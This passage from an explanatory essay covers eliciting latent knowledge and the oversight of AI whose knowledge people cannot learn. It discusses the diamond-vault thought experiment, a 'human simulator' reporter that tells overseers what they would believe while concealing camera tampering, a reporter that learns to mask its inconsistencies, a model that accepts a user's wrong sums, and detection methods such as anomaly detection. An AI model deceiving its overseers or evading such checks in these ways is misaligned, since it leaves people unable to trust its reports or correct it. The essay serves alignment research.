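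In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is written both in 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The program confirms that each line follows by fixed rules from the stated definitions and assumptions, and a person can run it without knowing what a nuclear force is.

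In early November, a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, was still checking whether the definitions in the Lean version matched the standard ones and whether that version agreed with the prose (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). In a statement on 25 November, they wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, but people have to decide "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

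Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, wrote in the Russian trade press in mid-November that nobody could fully make sense of the argument, but that is a journalist's summary from before the full release of the material. Better evidence comes from the committee that accepted the result. Douglas and colleagues intend to organize meetings "to facilitate understanding of these remarkable developments", which suggests that they think the work of understanding is still to come. OpenAI seems to have expected this, since it arranged for outside experts to work through each of its new proofs and write explanations that people could follow, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese news report.

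The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates this gap. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics until a mathematician and Claude solved it in November 2026. 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, puts the formal proof at about 17 million lines. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, without pausing to think, would take about 590 days. A computer has checked the whole proof. Mathematicians may find a much shorter explanation of why the hypothesis is true, but they didn't have to wait for one before relying on the result.

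Checking a result means running a procedure that reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. Understanding it means seeing why it holds, well enough to use the idea elsewhere or to notice when it stops applying. Valsorda could do both within two days. The Yang–Mills committee could check its result within a month, and has started working to understand it.

The premise that people extend their picture of the world only by changes they understand is too strong for formal mathematics, because people can accept a fact and rely on it without understanding why it is true. The proof does not affect the premise about how much effort understanding takes. Physicists have had the material for a few weeks, and no one can tell yet whether they will need a semester or a generation to absorb its ideas.

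### No checker for the diamond

No proof checker can settle whether the diamond is still in the vault. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from assumptions, so somebody could in principle prove that a vault built from transistors of a certain kind will keep its diamond. But the attack in the ELK paper uses a property of transistors that nobody knows about. The assumptions would leave that property out, so the diamond would be gone even though the proof was valid.

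Valsorda's method doesn't work for the vault either. He could test Claude's account because it had to reproduce published numbers exactly, and no rival account did. The corresponding evidence in the vault is the camera footage, which would look the same whether the diamond is on the pedestal or someone has corrupted the camera's memory.

Some questions in physics fall between these cases. 虎嗅网 reports that some researchers have used GPT-6 Astra to develop new proposals for a theory of quantum gravity. Neither experiments nor computers can currently test these proposals, so physicists have to understand them to judge them. The same article describes a worry that young physicists, who used to build their intuition through long calculations, may lose that training now that AI does the calculations. If that happens, people could become less able to learn from AI as the amount to learn grows, though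 this has not yet been shown.

### The ratio that nobody has measured

The cost argument depends on how much it costs to teach people what an AI knows, relative to the cost of training the AI. No study appears to have measured this ratio for any system.

The closest available figure comes from the chess study. Schut and colleagues found that their student network could learn a concept in 50 training epochs, whereas AlphaZero's self-play takes between 10,000 and 100,000 to reach the same point. Teaching was therefore about 200 to 2,000 times faster than discovery. That is encouraging for the builder, but the student was a slightly earlier version of the teacher and learned by gradient descent. People can't learn that way, and the breaker's argument starts from that difference. The figure also covers only concepts that had passed the teachability filter.

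There is only fragmentary evidence of how much it takes to teach human learners. Raju's problems cost less than $3 of computation for each correct answer and would take an expert about a day, but those figures are for solving a problem, not for teaching someone else what the solver saw. The grandmasters' lessons were short, and nobody compared the resources they took with those used to train AlphaZero. Even precise figures for each of these lessons would leave the total unknown, because nearly every lesson that people have so far learned from a superhuman system was either selected because it looked easy to teach or noticed because it was easy to state. In the invented example, anyone who had measured only the first 20 lessons, at half a unit each, would have estimated 20 units for all 40 instead of 210.

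## Can people oversee an AI whose knowledge they cannot learn?

Nobody knows how hard it would be to teach people everything an AI knows, so overseers have to plan for the possibility that they will never learn some of it. *Scalable oversight* methods, such as debate and iterated amplification, help people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. Christiano and colleagues conclude that even if these methods overcame every other difficulty, they would not solve ELK in the worst case, where people cannot learn some of what the AI knows. The methods can improve the labels only up to the limit of people's understanding, and a human simulator can still reproduce those labels.

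In practice the outlook may be better. Christiano and colleagues find that people who are optimistic about AI alignment usually seem to rely on one of two hopes. Some expect honesty to come easily, because a reporter trained on questions people can answer confidently may keep answering honestly when the questions get harder. Others accept that ELK will be a problem for superintelligent AI but think people can manage for a while with weaker, comprehensible systems trained by debate or recursive reward modelling. Those systems could then help find a better method.

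The counterexample refutes neither hope. But the second requires developers to delay training more capable, incomprehensible systems until the better method is available, and competition could make that difficult.

If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would push debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling "as far as we can". They would also train many reporters on different data and reject a plan if any one of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that goes wrong on unfamiliar cases is most likely giving the answer people would believe anyway, so one report of tampering deserves more trust than a majority reporting none. This stops working if someone trains the reporters to be alarming, or to disagree for the sake of variety. Real simulators of human beliefs may also be less accurate than the ideal one in the counterexample,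 and better-informed people setting trickier tests would catch more of them. But Christiano and colleagues expect that the whole package will almost certainly fail once models are large enough to run learning or planning processes inside the network.

### An honest "no" without the physics

*Narrow elicitation* asks only for honest answers to plain questions that people already understand, and leaves the AI's other knowledge where it is.

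Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with overseers who believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. The AI doesn't have to teach them about germs. If ten guests fall ill after a party, it should answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that the overseers call miasma. If a bioterrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned all ten, it should answer that there was no miasma, even though the overseers would have inferred that there was. Miasma is a much less clear concept than a diamond on a pedestal, and they admit that it is too confused to make a fair test of any method.

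The overseers need to know whether the ordinary explanation for what they see is true. If a chair looks the same as it did a minute ago, the ordinary explanation is that nothing happened to it. If someone has swapped in a carefully matched copy, an AI that gives this explanation is plainly wrong, however exotic the method of swapping. The AI may attribute the rest of what happened to chance, or to something beyond human understanding.

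Narrow elicitation makes the honest answer short and easy to understand, which greatly reduces what people have to learn to use the AI's answers. In the invented example with a hundred ways to tamper with the camera, an honest "no" on the 81st attack would protect the diamond without any lessons. But without the lessons nobody can label that attack correctly, so the training data still don't distinguish between the two reporters, and developers still need a way to train the AI to give the honest answer.

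Plain questions can also miss some kinds of manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for you, and five years later you decide to spend your life making paperclips. At every point, an overseer who asked would have learned that you were fed, unharmed and still yourself. Christiano and colleagues hope to handle such cases by comparing possible futures. You would have had no strong preference among the advertisements you might have seen, and in nearly all the resulting futures you don't care about paperclips. The future in which you do is therefore suspect, even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked. This approach, which they call their current best guess, needs an AI that can answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and they aren't sure that solving ELK would provide one.

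### Catching a liar without knowing the trick

The pattern of the two reporters' answers might distinguish them if labels can't. Christiano and colleagues consider a case in which the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of faking the picture, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Some plans repeatedly access one memory location. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera and raises the chance of a faked picture to 49%. People can see these memory accesses in a plan but think they are harmless.

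For such plans, the predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe half the time. The human simulator explains this using human beliefs, under which a real rescue and a faked picture are equally likely. So it reports a rescue in about 25% of cases and tampering in another 25%, and almost never both, since either is enough to explain the picture. If the two events were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a rescue 1% of the time, with no strange tendency for one to exclude the other.

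So people could notice that something is wrong with the simulator's answers without learning what the memory accesses do. Developers could penalize the suspicious pattern during training.

The breaker replies that a reporter could also learn to look consistent. It could use a model somewhat better than the human one to guess where people's expectations go wrong, and adjust its answers to hide the pattern. For a very large predictor, that might still take less computation than honest translation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this argument "very far from watertight" and suggests that some consistency check may exist that makes honesty take less computation than faking consistency. This idea seems to rest more on intuition than theory at present, but it is one of the few approaches that don't depend on teaching people more.

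### Letting optimization choose the beliefs

The builder's next move in the ELK game is more radical. If gradient descent finds better pictures of the world than science does, people could let optimization choose their picture for them. *Imitative generalization* works roughly like this:

1. Developers define a space of changes that people could make to their beliefs about the world.
2. They train a model to predict what a person, helped by AI assistants, would forecast after adopting any given change.
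3. They search for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.
4. A person adopts the winning change, operates the vault with it, and labels the results.

The search can use as much computation as training the unaligned benchmark would have taken. If it works, people get the best picture of the world that can be found with that much computation, rather than the best one science could reach with it. A simulator of the science-educated human would then fail in training, because people could stage attacks that such a human wouldn't understand.

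Christiano and colleagues grant that all the technical parts work, as they did for debate, and the breaker still wins. The builder hopes that the search will add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" alone. But the search selects only for good forecasts, and the best forecaster may not use those concepts, a problem called ontology mismatch. A person who adopted a picture of the world without them could predict the video very well and still not know how to label anything else. Worse, the search might keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, and people might not notice.

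The obvious example of a mismatch is an AI that thinks in atoms, or in some physics that people haven't discovered, while people think in solid objects. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't consider that case very likely, but if it did occur, science might do unusually well at working out how the new structures produce the familiar objects. The AI could also think at a higher level than people do, making long-range predictions from principles of sociology in which individual people never appear. The paper is most concerned about a messy mismatch that fits neither description.

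People would at least be able to inspect the finished net. As with the aliens' simulation code, they might match its parts to familiar objects far faster than they could have built the net themselves. The correct match might be obvious once somebody proposed it. Developers could then use whatever makes it obvious as a training signal that rewards the reporter for finding that match.

Nobody has described how people would tell the right match from a wrong one for an arbitrary net. Christiano and colleagues would accept a procedure too slow to run in practice, if they could convince themselves that a team of people could carry it out with enough time. Without such a procedure, the developers have to search for any translation that fits their labels, and they may find the human simulator again. For the vault, they have nothing like the published curve seeds to check a proposed match against,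 though it is reasonable to hope that people could recognize the right one quickly.

### Training the AI to think like us

Developers might prevent the mismatch by rewarding the AI for using human concepts. The version proposed under ARC's prize announcement would give the AI a higher score if people doing "digital neuroscience" could easily find familiar things in its network, such as neurons for diamonds and robbers. ARC objected that this was uncompetitive.

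Another commenter reasonably asked why this objection didn't count against every proposal, since all of them add some overhead. ARC answered that it matters whether the overhead falls on the reporter or the predictor. If training the reporter takes 10% as much computation as training the predictor, a method that doubles the reporter's computation raises the total only modestly. But forcing the predictor to use human concepts could take away the ideas that make it good at predicting.

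The objection also no longer holds if developers agree to accept a slightly worse predictor. ARC pointed to a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, as an attempt along those lines. So the objection is partly a prediction about how companies and governments will behave. A society that could enforce such an agreement could choose from more methods than ARC allows itself.

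An agreement still wouldn't settle what to reward. In a second reply, ARC observed that a model rewarded for containing interesting things might develop neurons that look interesting but play no part in its predictions. To rule that out, researchers would need a definition of a good interpretation, and nobody had one that worked. If the most efficient way of thinking is alien, they would also have to show that for every alien model there is one that people can understand and that performs as well.

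### Describing a better evaluator

A more recent approach tries to change which evaluator the AI's answers are meant to satisfy, without changing the AI's concepts. In *evaluation-conditioned training*, which Harris and colleagues published in August 2026, developers attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they deploy the model, they describe a better evaluator than any described in training. They hope the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator and will extend that pattern to the better one.

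They tried this in two small experiments. In the first, they trained a language model on responses to political questions written from four slanted perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, with the slant stated in each prompt. They then asked it to write for an "unbiased" evaluator and had another model judge whether it treated opposing requests alike. In the second, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied, and the prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which was between 33% and 100% during training and 0% in the test.

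As controls, Harris and colleagues trained models without labels and models with shuffled labels.

| Training | Political requests treated even-handedly | Wrong sums accepted | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| Original model, no further training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |

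Correct labels clearly helped in both experiments, but the political model was still less even-handed than it had been before training on slanted text. The arithmetic result is an average over nine runs that differed widely. In six runs the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it remained about as likely to agree as the original model.

The arithmetic experiment was also easier than it first looks. Correctly rejecting a wrong sum always earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, in proportion to the stated suggestibility. Rejecting it therefore earned more when suggestibility was below about 67%, and the model saw many such cases in training. At 0%, it had to extend a rule it had already seen. The vault's developers can't provide similar examples, because no evaluator in training understands the 81st attack.

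A commenter under the prize announcement had suggested a similar method years earlier, which was to train the reporter against an easily fooled evaluator, punish it for imitating her, and repeat with stronger and stronger evaluators until it learned never to deceive. ARC replied that the reporter might go straight to imitating the best evaluator people could ever produce. Likewise, a model told that its evaluator knows everything might answer as the best-informed human would.

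Harris and colleagues discuss a related worry, that a model may discount a description of an evaluator if it thinks the evaluator isn't real. They expect models to take such descriptions at least somewhat seriously, but say they are uncertain. They also argue that describing the flaws in their feedback is easier for developers than removing them. That seems right for known flaws, such as a weakness for flattery, and these are common enough to make the method useful, but the counterexample concerns flaws people don't know about.

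### Explanations that nobody has to read

ARC's later work drops the requirement that people understand. The idea goes back to an appendix of the ELK paper, where Christiano and colleagues noted that the two reporters would give consistent answers for different reasons. A direct translator's answers would be consistent because the predictor tracks a real diamond from one minute to the next, while a simulator would look for a consistent story.

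In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (2022) turned this into a strategy that examines the predictor directly. Developers collect cases in which they are sure nobody tampered with the camera, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to predict video that keeps showing a diamond. In those cases, the explanation should depend on the diamond actually staying in place. When the AI proposes a new plan, the developers check whether the same explanation still accounts for the predicted video. If the video looks right for some other reason, they reject the plan.

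The explanation is a formal object that a computer finds and checks, so people don't have to be able to follow it. It is a little like the machine-checked proofs that mathematicians now rely on before they understand them, although the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for probabilistic arguments, not strict proofs. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that finding an explanation people can comprehend is probably "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all. It adds that a precise definition of the goal might let researchers automate the search with gradient descent, the same process that outpaced human science in the counterexample.

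This is the most direct answer to the argument that lessons would take too many resources, because it removes the need for them. It requires other work instead, and no one has shown that the amount is small. Researchers have to define what counts as an explanation, find one for a large network without using far more resources than training the network did, and decide whether it applies to a new case. Christiano warned that each of these steps could fail.

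An alarm would also show only that something unusual had happened. One reader of Christiano's post objected that in important cases people will often want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. A vault that stopped a thief in a new way might set off the same alarm as one that faked the picture, and overseers who couldn't follow either plan would have to reject both.

Simpler detectors, which look for unusual internal activity without any formal explanation, have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested several on language models deliberately trained to behave oddly in some situations. The detectors picked out the odd cases very well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. They might already be useful where a missed case does little harm, but that doesn't include guarding a diamond against an AI that can plan around the guards.
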